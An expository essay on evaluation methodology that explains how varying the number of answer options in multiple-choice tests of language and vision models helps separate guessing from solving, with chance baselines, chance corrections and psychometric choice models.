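# Using the number of answer options to tell guessing from solving in multiple-choice tests of language and vision models

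## What changing the number of options is meant to show

A multiple-choice test gives the test-taker a question and a short list of possible answers, one of which is right. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Multiple choice is now the standard way to test them, and researchers test vision models, which take images as well as text, in much the same way.

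Multiple-choice tests are popular because a script can mark them by comparing letters. But a test-taker who knows nothing still gets some questions right. With four options, blind guessing scores about 25%, so a model's score of 60% is an unknown mix of questions it solved and lucky guesses.

One way to tell guessing from solving is to ask the same questions again with more wrong options. Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely, but a model that had already worked out the answer should still choose it.

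### The format and how a model sits it

The option count, or k, is the number of answers offered with a question, including the correct one. The wrong answers are called distractors. The key is the option that the test's makers mark as correct. It is usually the true answer, but *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 350 wrong keys among questions from an older, very widely used test.

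That older test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They collected its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources online. The questions cover 57 subjects and have four options each. One of the mathematics questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The original options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76. The two-option version below drops two wrong options from the original, and the ten-option version adds six illustrative ones.

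| Option count (k) | Options on offer (key in bold) | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75, **76** | 50% |
| 4 | 75, **76**, 22, 23 | 25% |
| 10 | 75, **76**, 22, 23, 74, 77, 50, 99, 100, 125 | 10% |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the language model a prompt that began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject and up to five solved examples, followed by the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. They took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer.

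More recent tests often let the model write out its reasoning before naming a letter, which a script extracts. The script's rules can affect the score. In MMLU-Pro, the script picks an option at random if it finds no letter, so some of the guessing reflected in the score may come from the script rather than the model.

Testing a vision model also requires giving it the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) either supplies the picture alongside the typed question and options, or puts everything into a single screenshot or photograph, so that the model has to read the question from the image. Either way, the result is an accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key.

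### From the scores to the inference

Take two imaginary models that answer the same large set of questions at three option counts.

| | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A scores exactly 1/k each time, the score expected from random guessing. Adding eight more distractors does not lower Model B's accuracy. If Model B had worked out 76 before looking at the options, then 74 and 125 would be no harder to reject than 22 was. An option-count curve plots accuracy against the number of options, ideally for the same questions throughout. Model A's curve falls steeply and then levels off towards zero, while Model B's is a horizontal line.

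Model B's constant 90% is a little odd, though. If it had guessed on the tenth of the questions it couldn't solve, some guesses would have been right, and it would have scored 95% with two options, 92.5% with four and 91% with ten. To stay at 90%, it has to get the same tenth wrong every time. That can happen if it makes a mistake that leads to one of the listed answers. For example, a model that subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to add one gets 75, finds 75 on the list at every option count, and picks it with full confidence. So a model whose score stays flat is certain of its answers, but it may be wrong about some of them.

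Most real models fall somewhere between A and B. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, asked models to predict which of several recipes for training a small neural network would give the best result, and rebuilt the questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 recipes to choose from. They supposed that a model is certain on a share *a* of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, which gives

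accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/k.

In this know-or-guess model, the second term shrinks as k grows, and accuracy falls towards *a*, which Ren and colleagues take to be the tested model's real ability. The formula accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the scores of each of the four models they tried. That is a good fit, but they had only five points per model, and including the one at k = 1, where every model scores 100% because there is only one option, improves the fit.

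*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (2025) compares 5 and 11 options on school arithmetic problems, and two of the models it tests resemble the imaginary pair. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, which is consistent with solving the problems. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, scored nearly 22 points lower with 11 options than with 5 in one version of the test. Guessing alone can't explain that drop, because the accuracy of blind guessing falls only 11 points, from 20% to about 9%. The extra options must also have hurt Gemma in some other way, perhaps by drawing it away from answers it would have picked from a shorter list.

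### Three things that "solving" can mean

So far, "solving" has covered any way a model can confidently arrive at 76. There are at least three, and for most purposes an evaluator cares which one the model used.

The model may recall the answer. MMLU's questions came from public web pages, and the test itself has been public since 2020, so the model's training text may well have included this exact list of numbers followed by "76" or "B". A model can also recall a fact without having seen the question. A question about the capital of France requires only this kind of recall, which is a legitimate way to answer.

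A model may instead work out the answer by subtracting 25 from 100 and adding one to get 76. A model that can do this can also count the numbers from 31 to 212, which a model with only the stored answer can't. A model may also know a rule but fail to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could correctly expand the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

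The remaining way is to recognise the best option, using clues in the list itself. A model that hasn't worked out an answer may rule out 22 and 23 as far too small, then take the closeness of 75 and 76 as a sign that the question tests for an off-by-one error, as questions of this sort usually do. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, show formally that a model without options has to produce a response that belongs to the set of correct answers, while a model with options only has to separate one correct answer from several incorrect ones, which can be a good deal easier. In one of their examples, DeepSeek v3 picks the correct option for an MMLU-Pro question but gives a wrong answer to the same question when the options are removed.

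How much the options help a model depends on whether it sees them before or after reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether the options appeared and whether the model reasoned before or after seeing them. Large models that could reason over the options tended to do much better than they did on the same questions without options. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without them.

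The curve of accuracy against number of options is flat for both recall and derivation. A model that has memorised the answer 76 and a model that has computed it will each find 76 in a list of two options or ten, so adding distractors can't distinguish them. The curve bears on how certain a model is of its answer, but not on where that certainty came from.

To detect memorised answers, evaluators have to change something other than the number of options. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) kept that number the same but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Having memorised the original answer helps only if the model also checks and rejects the remaining options. On MMLU, the models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy, but the losses varied widely. On the English questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from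 72% to 60% and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%.

Memorisation may not explain all of that loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is seldom right. Still, two models that were only six points apart on the original questions were 51 points apart on the changed ones, and adding more ordinary distractors might not have revealed this difference.

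The effect of adding options is harder to predict when a model recognises the answer among them. If it checks each option properly, for example by counting up from 25 to see where a list of that length would end, ten options only mean more checking, and accuracy stays flat. If it picks the option that looks most plausible, each new distractor is another chance for a wrong answer to look better than the right one, so accuracy falls even though the model never guessed blindly. Some questions also have no answer apart from their options. In ArchitectureIQ, for example, asking which recipe will do best means nothing until the candidates are listed. A longer list makes such a problem bigger, so a model with real but imperfect judgement should be expected to make mistakes more often with ten options than with two.

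### Why test makers went to ten options, and once to a hundred

Four options were enough while models were weak. In 2020 the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 25% and 26% on MMLU, no better than chance, and the largest reached 43.9%. By 2024 the leading models were clustered at 86% to 87%. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of options, because three distractors leave room for lucky guesses and for shortcuts, meaning cues that point to the correct answer without the work the question was supposed to require. They used ten options for MMLU-Pro. Yue and colleagues had a similar worry about image questions, some of which text-only models were getting right without the image, and they also went from four options to ten. The practice has continued with *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of 26,529 graduate-level questions that averages 9.67 options per question.

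*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) uses a Korean spelling task in which chance accuracy drops from 25% with four options to 1% with a hundred. Lee and Son argue that a model given a short list can rule out some distractors and guess among the remaining options, and that this is almost impossible to distinguish from knowing the answer.

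These changes usefully make the exam harder and reduce the role of luck, but telling guessing from solving requires scores on the same questions at several option counts. Comparing a model's MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores isn't enough, because Wang and colleagues also removed easy questions and added new ones, so the gap between the scores reflects all of these changes. Having ten options also doesn't automatically remove shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and it beat chance on ten-option tests as well.

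### The work in order

To run the test properly, an evaluator first calculates the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from a stated guessing strategy. For uniform guessing on a question with k options, it is 1/k. A test with a nominal ten options may have fewer on many questions, so the average chance level has to be calculated from the actual number of options on each question. Before seeing any results, the evaluator then writes down how accuracy would change with the number of options under each way of answering. Without these predictions, almost any drop in accuracy as options are added can later be interpreted as evidence of guessing.

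The evaluator then builds the option sets, keeping the question and the correct answer fixed. Every added distractor has to be wrong but plausible. Adding 4,000,000 to the list of answers above would raise k by one but make the question no harder for a model that can tell a big number from a small one. The evaluator then runs the model on the same questions at every option count, shuffling the options so that a bias toward the letter B isn't mistaken for knowledge.

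Interpreting the result requires comparing the measured curve with the predicted ones, not just checking whether it fell. The last step is to cross-check the result with other kinds of tests, such as hiding the question, hiding the options or removing the correct answer from the list, because two quite different ways of answering can produce the same curve.

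## Working out the score that guessing would give

The 25% quoted so far for four-option questions is the chance level for one kind of guesser under one marking rule. A guesser that always picks C can score above or below 25%, and so can one whose answers go through a script that can't read some of them. Before comparing a model with chance, an evaluator has to say which guesser and marking rule the chance level applies to.

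### From one question to a whole test

The usual guesser picks each of the k options with equal probability, so it picks the correct one with probability 1/k, wherever that option appears. Yauney and Mimno (2024) write out the proof in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, and it doesn't require the correct answers to be spread evenly over the letters. If every correct answer on a four-option test were C, this guesser would still be right a quarter of the time on average.

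The expected score on a whole test is the average of these success rates. When every question has the same number of options, that average is just 1/k. When the numbers differ, the evaluator works out 1/k for each question separately and then takes the mean. For 83 questions with ten options and 17 with four, this gives

(83 × 0.10 + 17 × 0.25) / 100 = 12.55%, or about 12.6%.

Averaging the option counts and then taking the reciprocal gives too low a score for guessing. The mean count here is 8.98, and 1/8.98 is 11.1%, which is more than a percentage point too low. Cutting a question from ten options to four adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a lucky guess, while going from ten to sixteen removes less than four, so questions with few options raise the average chance by more than questions with many options lower it. The error is always in this direction when option counts vary, and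 it makes a model that only guesses appear to score above chance.

On MMLU-Pro, the shortcut of dividing 100% by the mean number of options causes only a small error. Wang and colleagues report that 83% of the questions have ten options and the rest have fewer, because reviewers removed options that had been added as wrong answers but turned out to be correct. The mean is 9.47 options, which implies a mean of about 6.9 for the questions with fewer than ten. Guessing would therefore score 10.8% or slightly more on average, compared with 10.6% by the shortcut and 10% if every question had ten options.

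The number of options per question, k, can vary more in real exams. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, averaged 1/k over multiple-choice questions from Tel Aviv University and got an expected guessing score of 28%, the same as for a test with about 3.6 options on every question.

### Correcting a score for chance

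A score of 60% means more on a ten-option test than on a four-option one, because guessing contributes less to it. Chance-corrected accuracy puts the two on one scale:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The numerator is the model's score minus the average score from guessing, and the denominator is a perfect score minus that same average. Uniform guessing therefore gives 0 on average, and a perfect score gives 1. A raw score of 60% becomes 46.7% with four options and 55.6% with ten.

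Examiners have long had another way to do this, which is to take off 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer. A uniform guesser on a four-option question gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the other three quarters, so it breaks even. The average score per question under this rule is

accuracy − (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1) = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1),

and dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by k gives the formula for chance-corrected accuracy. The two methods are the same. In the example, 60 right and 40 wrong on four-option questions gives 60 − 40/3, or 46.7 points out of 100.

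*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses the deduction because its topics differ in how many options the questions have, citing Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993). When a single test mixes option counts, deducting question by question can give a slightly different result from correcting the overall score. Take the 100-question test above and a model that gets 60 right. If all 40 of its mistakes are on ten-option questions, the deductions leave 55.6 points. If 17 are on the four-option questions and the other 23 are on ten-option questions, they leave 51.8. Putting the overall accuracy and the 12.55% chance level into the formula gives 54.3% in both cases. Either method is defensible, but an evaluator comparing models should stick to one.

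The correction assumes the know-or-guess model from the introduction, so it counts every wrong answer as a failed guess. On four-option questions, there should be one lucky guess for every three failed ones, so the correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer.

The corrected score is the share of questions a model knows only if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. Otherwise it can be too low or too high. The imaginary Model B, which scored 90% at every option count, never guessed, so it had no luck to remove. Yet its corrected score is 80% with two options, 86.7% with four and 88.9% with ten, so it rises with the number of options even though the raw score doesn't. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question and then guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, or 33.3% after correction, without being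 certain of any answer. I would therefore be wary of reading the corrected score as a measure of how much a model knows.

### Guessers with habits

Many models favour particular letters when they don't know the answer. A model that always guesses C scores the share of questions whose correct answer is C. More generally, if a model picks letters without regard to content, its expected score is the sum, over the letters, of how often it picks each letter times how often that letter is correct. When the correct answers are spread evenly over k options, this sum is 1/k whichever letters the model favours. When they aren't, the highest expected score such a model can get is the share of correct answers at the most common position, so that share is worth reporting as a second baseline.

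Shuffling the options at random doesn't spread the correct answers evenly across the letters in a small test. In a test of 100 questions, the most common letter will be correct about 30 times on average with four options, and about 15 times with ten. A model that always picks that letter will therefore score about five points above chance. Placing the correct answer in each position equally often removes this advantage.

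When questions have different numbers of options, the score from always picking the same letter depends on the letter. On the test with 83 ten-option and 17 four-option questions, always picking A from well-shuffled options scores 12.55%, the same as uniform guessing, but always picking J scores only 8.3% because the four-option questions have no J.

A model can also favor an option because of its wording. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made "None of the other answers" correct on every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues avoided this by varying which answer they replaced with "No other option is correct". On questions with n options, the phrase replaced the right answer in 1/n of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. A model that always chose the phrase would therefore score 1/n, the same as uniform guessing.

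### When one mark needs several right answers

Some tests ask about the same thing more than once and give credit only if every answer is right. This lowers the chance level by an amount that depends on whether a guesser's answers are linked.

*VLM²-Bench* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision models can match objects and people across images, partly with pairs of true-or-false questions. In some pairs, one question proposes the right answer and the other proposes a distractor. The paper sets chance at 25% for these pairs, because two independent coin flips get both right that often. In other pairs, the second statement negates the first. For example, one statement is that the images show the same pet, and the other is that they don't. A guesser that never contradicts itself gets both right or both wrong, so the paper sets chance at 50% for these pairs.

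A guesser scores that 50% only if its two answers are consistent, and a model's may not be. A model that flips a coin for each statement separately gets 25%, and one that always answers "true" gets zero. LongVA-7B scored 26.7% and 21.5% on the two sets of negated pairs, which is far below 50% but roughly what separate coin flips would give. A tendency to answer "true" may also explain some of the scores below 25% on the other pairs. A model that answers "true" 80% of the time, whatever the statement, gets both statements right with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 16.6% on one of these tasks.

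In circular scoring, the evaluator asks a question with k options k times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position, and gives the mark only if the model answers correctly every time. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to reduce position bias in a test of how well vision models understand Polish language and culture. It gives the chance of earning the mark by guessing as (1/k)^k, which is 1 in 256 for four options.

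This formula assumes that the model's guesses are independent across rotations. But a model that can't solve the question might pick one option because of its content, wherever that option appears. It then passes all k rotations whenever that option happens to be correct, which is 1/k of the time. A model that always picks the same letter can never pass, because the correct answer has that letter in only one rotation.

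| Guesser under circular scoring | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh in each rotation | 25% | 0.39% | 0.00000001% |
| Always picks the same content | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Always picks the same letter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the Polish results, six model set-ups scored between 4.35% and 29.08% on the multiple-choice questions after Kołos and colleagues removed the images. The published random baseline is 0.38%, but the questions have 4.29 options on average, so a guesser with stable preferences would score at least 23%. GPT-5.4 and a reasoning version of Gemma 4 both scored about 24%, which is what such a guesser would get. Only the top score, from a reasoning version of Qwen3.5, is noticeably higher. The models may still have been using what they knew, but scoring far above 0.38% isn't good evidence that they were.

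An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the same rotations and averaging accuracy over them. All three guessers in the table then score 1/k.

### Replies that the script can't read

The chance level also depends on how the marking script treats a reply in which it finds no letter. The MMLU-Pro script picks an option at random, while other scripts mark the reply wrong. If the script finds no letter in a share u of the replies, a model that guesses uniformly among k options scores 1/k on average under the first rule and (1 − u)/k under the second.

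In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight small language models on a corrected subset of MMLU, using a script that marks unreadable replies wrong. The script couldn't read an average of 5.5% of replies when the models answered freely and 8.2% when they reasoned step by step, but only 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed format. If 8.2% of replies were unreadable, a model guessing uniformly at random on four-option questions would score about 23% instead of 25%.

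Many of the lost replies did contain an answer. When Molfese and colleagues extracted the answers with a language model instead of the script, average accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 57.6% to 60.3%. With reasoning, the script also missed a larger share of replies in science and mathematics (11.3%) than in the humanities (5.3%).

For an option-count test, the random fallback is the more troublesome rule. Suppose a model solves every question but writes 8% of its answers in a form the script can't read. If the script picks randomly for those, the model scores 96% with two options, 94% with four and 92.8% with ten. A model that solves 92% of the questions and guesses the rest would be expected to get the same scores, but here the script did all the guessing. If the script marks unreadable replies wrong instead, the model scores 92% at every option count.

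Marking unreadable replies wrong can push a guessing model's score below 1/k and its chance-corrected score below zero. The evaluator can instead treat an unreadable reply as examiners treat a blank, with no points and no deduction, which keeps a guesser's expected corrected score at zero. If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also take the most probable of the valid letters. Raman and colleagues do this in STEER-ME, partly because invalid outputs can make a model look worse than random. In either case, the evaluator should report the share of unreadable replies at each option count. It also helps to check the search pattern before adding options, because MMLU-Pro's accepts only the letters A to J, so an answer of K, the eleventh option, would be unreadable.

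### How far above chance is far enough

A guesser's score varies by chance. On n questions with k options each, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with mean n/k and standard deviation √(n × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k)). For 100 questions, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is about 4.3 with four options, while with ten options they are 10 and 3. The probability that a guesser gets at least a given number right is the sum of the probabilities of that number and every higher one.

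A score is commonly treated as better than guessing if a guesser would reach it less than 5% of the time. On 100 questions with four options each, a model needs 33 right answers, which a guesser reaches 4.5% of the time. With ten options it needs 16, which a guesser reaches 4.0% of the time. After correction for chance, these scores are 10.7% and 6.7%, so the ten-option test can detect a smaller amount of knowledge. Tests with more questions can detect even smaller amounts. On 1,000 four-option questions, a score a little over 27% is enough. When the number of options varies within a test, Yauney and Mimno replace the binomial distribution with a version that allows each question its own success rate.

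A model that scores below the threshold isn't necessarily guessing every answer. One that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching the threshold of 33 on the four-option test, and about a one-in-three chance of reaching 16 on the ten-option test.

Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't necessarily help to tell guessing from solving. Gabay and colleagues asked the models each question ten times, five with a plain prompt and five with a request for step-by-step reasoning. LLaMA 3 8B averaged 31.0% on the multiple-choice questions, against 28% for guessing. The sample probably included about 170 such questions, which would give a guesser's score a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so guessing could easily produce a lead of three points. Treating the ten rounds as 1,700 separate questions would shrink the standard deviation to 1.1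 points and make the lead look significant, but this is valid only if the model guesses afresh each time. Gabay and colleagues concluded that the model did not score significantly above chance, which seems right.

Trying several prompts and reporting the best result makes the score expected from guessing even higher. A fair comparison for the best score from ten prompts is the best score from ten guessers. If F is the probability that one guesser scores below a given mark, the probability that at least one of t guessers reaches that mark is 1 − F^t. On 100 four-option questions, the best of ten guessers gets at least 33 right about 37% of the time.

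| Number right out of 100 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one guesser | 25 | 10 |
| Needed to beat one guesser at the 5% level | 33 | 16 |
| Average for the best of ten guessers | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| Needed to beat the best of ten at the 5% level | 38 | 19 |

Yauney and Mimno propose replacing the usual baseline with the average best score among t random guessers, where t is the number of prompts tried. With 100 two-option questions and ten prompts, this baseline is 57.5% instead of 50%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise it to 57.5%. They tested it on six language models of about seven billion parameters each, compressed to make the tasks harder. For each of 16 tasks, they chose the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples. The best score beat the usual baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the new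 one.

Far fewer results change when the models are good and the prompts are few. In published results for 11 models on 15 harder tasks, with ten prompts each, only 3.3% of the scores above the usual baseline fell below the stronger one. The stronger baseline may also be somewhat too strict, because its calculation treats the t guessers as independent. A model often gives much the same answers to ten rewordings of a prompt, so it has fewer than ten independent chances to be lucky.

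A reader can apply the baseline only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with solved examples. In three of them, the researchers said they had reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those three teams gave the number of times it had used the evaluation questions. An evaluator can avoid needing this number by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, where the ordinary chance level applies.

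Using the same prompt at every option count also matters. If an evaluator picks the best of ten prompts separately at each option count, a pure guesser will average 57.5% with two options, 31.8% with four and 14.8% with ten. The usual correction for guessing would then suggest that it solved 15%, 9% and 5% of the questions, although it solved none.

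## The curves that guessing, elimination and solving predict

The paper *Generalized measurement error* describes three students answering a calculus question with five options, which is to find dy/dx when sin(xy) = x. The first knows the method and picks (d), which is correct. The second isn't sure whether the product rule applies, narrows the choice to (b) and (d), and picks (d) arbitrarily. The third hasn't studied the topic but may still guess (d), in which case all three get the same mark.

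Over many questions, whether each has two options or twenty, models that guess, eliminate wrong answers or solve the problem would get different scores, and an evaluator can calculate the differences in advance. The derivations below assume that added distractors are as tempting as the original ones, and that a longer list affects the model only by adding wrong answers it could choose.

### Knowing the answer or guessing

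Uniform guessing among k options scores 1/k, and the know-or-guess model from the introduction scores *a* + (1 − *a*)/k, where *a* is the share of questions on which the tested model is certain. Subtracting 1/k from the second formula leaves *a*(1 − 1/k), and dividing by 1 − 1/k leaves *a*. Under the know-or-guess model, raw accuracy therefore falls as options are added, while chance-corrected accuracy stays at *a*.

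The same formula has a long history in item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a correct answer to a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. In the three-parameter version, a test-taker finds the answer with probability p, which rises with ability, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, so the chance of a correct answer is p + (1 − p)g. If g is 1/k on every question, averaging over the test gives the know-or-guess formula, with *a* as the average of p. The formula therefore also holds when p is between 0 and 1 on some or all questions.

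San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck (2005), in *IRT Models for Ability-based Guessing*, point out that estimates of g are often not 1/k. Attractive distractors can push g below 1/k, and test-takers who eliminate some options before guessing can push it above. They built a model in which the chance of guessing correctly can depend on ability, and fitted it to Chilean school tests. More able pupils guessed better in the language test, but ability made no difference to guessing in the mathematics test, as the know-or-guess model requires.

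For language models, the weak point is the assumption that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. If it did, its choice among the wrong options would be unrelated to its ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, using the probabilities that 189 language models gave to each option letter on 31,554 questions. When they estimated the models' abilities from the wrong answers alone, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. So the wrong choices were far from random, at least for models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

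Fei and colleagues also treat the shift from knowing to guessing as gradual rather than sharp. In their model, fallback habits, such as favoring certain letters, affect a language model's answers more as a question gets harder relative to its ability. Balancing the position of the correct answer cancels out a preference for certain letters, but not a preference for certain wrong answers because of their content.

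### Ruling options out

The second calculus student eliminated some options and guessed among the others. Suppose a model rules out each distractor with probability *e*, independently of the rest, and never rules out the correct answer. With three options, there are two distractors and three cases:

- It rules out both with probability *e*², and is then certain to be right.
- It rules out one with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), and is then right half the time.
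- It rules out neither with probability (1 − *e*)², and is then right a third of the time.

Multiplying each probability by its success rate and adding them up gives (1 + *e* + *e*²)/3. The same calculation for k options gives

accuracy = (1 + *e* + *e*² + ... + *e*^(k−1))/k = (1 − *e*^k)/(k(1 − *e*)).

When *e* is 0, accuracy is 1/k. As *e* approaches 1, accuracy approaches 100% for any number of options. For values in between, *e*^k is negligible when the list is long, so accuracy is about 1/(1 − *e*) times chance. A model that rules out 81% of distractors does very well with four options, but with a hundred it still has to choose between the correct answer and about 19 distractors.

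*The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes a fuller version of the elimination model for human exams. In this version, each distractor has its own difficulty, and abler test-takers are more likely to reject it. The model is named after Leo Nedelsky, who in 1954 proposed setting pass marks by asking which options a borderline student would recognise as wrong. A two-option test can't distinguish elimination from knowing or guessing, because the test-taker either rejects the one distractor and is certain of the answer, or doesn't reject it and guesses at random.

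The assumption that a test-taker never rejects the correct answer is a strong one for a language model. A model that rejects the correct answer on a tenth of the questions, and never returns to it, can't score above 90% with any number of options. It is also doubtful that a model eliminates each distractor independently. A model that sees the whole list may reject 22 because 23 is next to it and both look too small, so one piece of reasoning removes both options. A model will also eliminate distractors more successfully on some questions than on others. In the extreme case, it rules out every distractor on some questions and none on the rest, and its curve is exactly the know-or-guess curve.

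### Comparing impressions

A model may also choose whichever option looks best without ruling any out. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice for decades in experiments on hearing and memory. For example, a listener hears several bursts of noise and has to say which one contains a faint tone.

Signal detection theory supposes that each option produces an impression of a certain strength and that the test-taker picks the strongest. For each distractor, the strength varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, following the normal distribution. For the correct answer, it varies by the same amount around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If the correct answer happens to have strength x, one distractor is weaker with probability Φ(x), the area under the normal curve below x. All k − 1 distractors are weaker with probability Φ(x)^(k−1). Averaging over the possible values of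 x gives

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the normal curve.

The integral has no simple solution for general k, so researchers have used tables. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives d′ for accuracies from 1% to 99% and up to 1,000 options. A score of 75% with four options corresponds to a d′ of 1.68. The same d′ gives about 88% with two options and 57% with ten.

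Their table skips from 32 options to 256, but *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives an approximation that covers 100. It treats the strongest distractor as roughly normal too, so the integral becomes Φ((d′ − m)/σ), with m and σ fitted separately for each option count. For 100 options, m is 2.50 and σ is 1.087, so a d′ of 1.68 gives about 23% correct. The correct answer is well above the average distractor, but the strongest of the 99 distractors usually exceeds it.

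Luce's rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, is simpler. Give each distractor a weight of 1 and the correct answer a weight of v. The test-taker picks each option in proportion to its weight, so

accuracy = v/(v + k − 1).

When v is 1, the accuracy v/(v + k − 1) equals 1/k, the same as uniform guessing. Correcting the accuracy for chance gives (v − 1)/(v + k − 1), which also falls as k grows. In *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, Smith (1982) calculates v from a score with the reverse formula, v = (k − 1) × accuracy/(1 − accuracy). For example, a score of 75% with four options gives v = 9.

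Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that picking the strongest impression produces Luce's rule when the noise follows a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. The double exponential produces very strong impressions more often than the normal does, so a long list is more likely to contain a distractor that makes a stronger impression than the correct answer.

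Smith found that the logarithm of v is almost proportional to d′ at any one option count up to about eleven, so the two are practically interchangeable there. But the constant of proportionality changes with the option count. If an evaluator fitted Luce's rule to each score of a model with a constant d′ of 1.68, v would be about 7.5 with two options, 9 with four, 12 with ten and 29 with a hundred. The model would seem to improve as options were added.

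People seem to follow the normal version more closely. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory*, a conference talk on human memory tasks, reports that when the number of options changed, d′ stayed stable but the parameter in Luce's rule varied. This may not apply to language models, whose randomness has a different source.

A language model turns its internal scores for the options into probabilities using softmax, which has the same form as Luce's rule. If the correct answer's score exceeds every distractor's by the logarithm of 9, softmax gives it a probability of 75% with four options and 50% with ten. Accuracy on such questions therefore falls from 75% to 50% if the evaluator draws answers at random from these probabilities, but stays at 100% if the evaluator takes the most probable letter, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU.

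Between these two cases, a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Halving the temperature squares v, so 9 becomes 81, and accuracy becomes 96% with four options and 90% with ten. Fei and colleagues similarly include a sharpness parameter for each model, because two models can rank the options identically but with different confidence. An evaluator who samples answers should therefore keep the temperature fixed across option counts, or the curve will reflect changes in temperature as well as the model's ability.

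When the evaluator takes the model's highest-scoring letter as its answer and the prompt never changes, repeated runs vary little or not at all. The noise in the formulas then represents differences between questions and between distractors. On some questions the model scores a distractor above the correct answer, and adding options makes this more likely.

Both formulas also assume that each distractor is a separate alternative. Luce's rule gives "seventy-five" its own weight even if the list already contains 75, but a model that has rejected 75 should reject "seventy-five" too. Ten reworded versions of one mistake will therefore lower accuracy less than ten different mistakes.

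### Computing an answer and looking for it

A model that works out the answer before looking at the options follows a different path. Say it gets the correct value on a share c of questions. On the rest, it has a wrong value, which may or may not be in the list. If it isn't, suppose that the model guesses. If m is the chance that the wrong value is in the list, then

accuracy = c + (1 − c)(1 − m)/k.

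When the list never contains the model's wrong values, m is 0 and this is the know-or-guess formula. When the list always contains them, m is 1 and accuracy is c at every option count. The imaginary Model B from the introduction, which stayed at 90%, is an example of the second case.

When a model's mistaken answer is among the options, the model does worse than if it knew nothing, because it confidently picks that answer and has no chance of a lucky guess. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test*, compared six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions and showed that under all of them, misinformation leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance.

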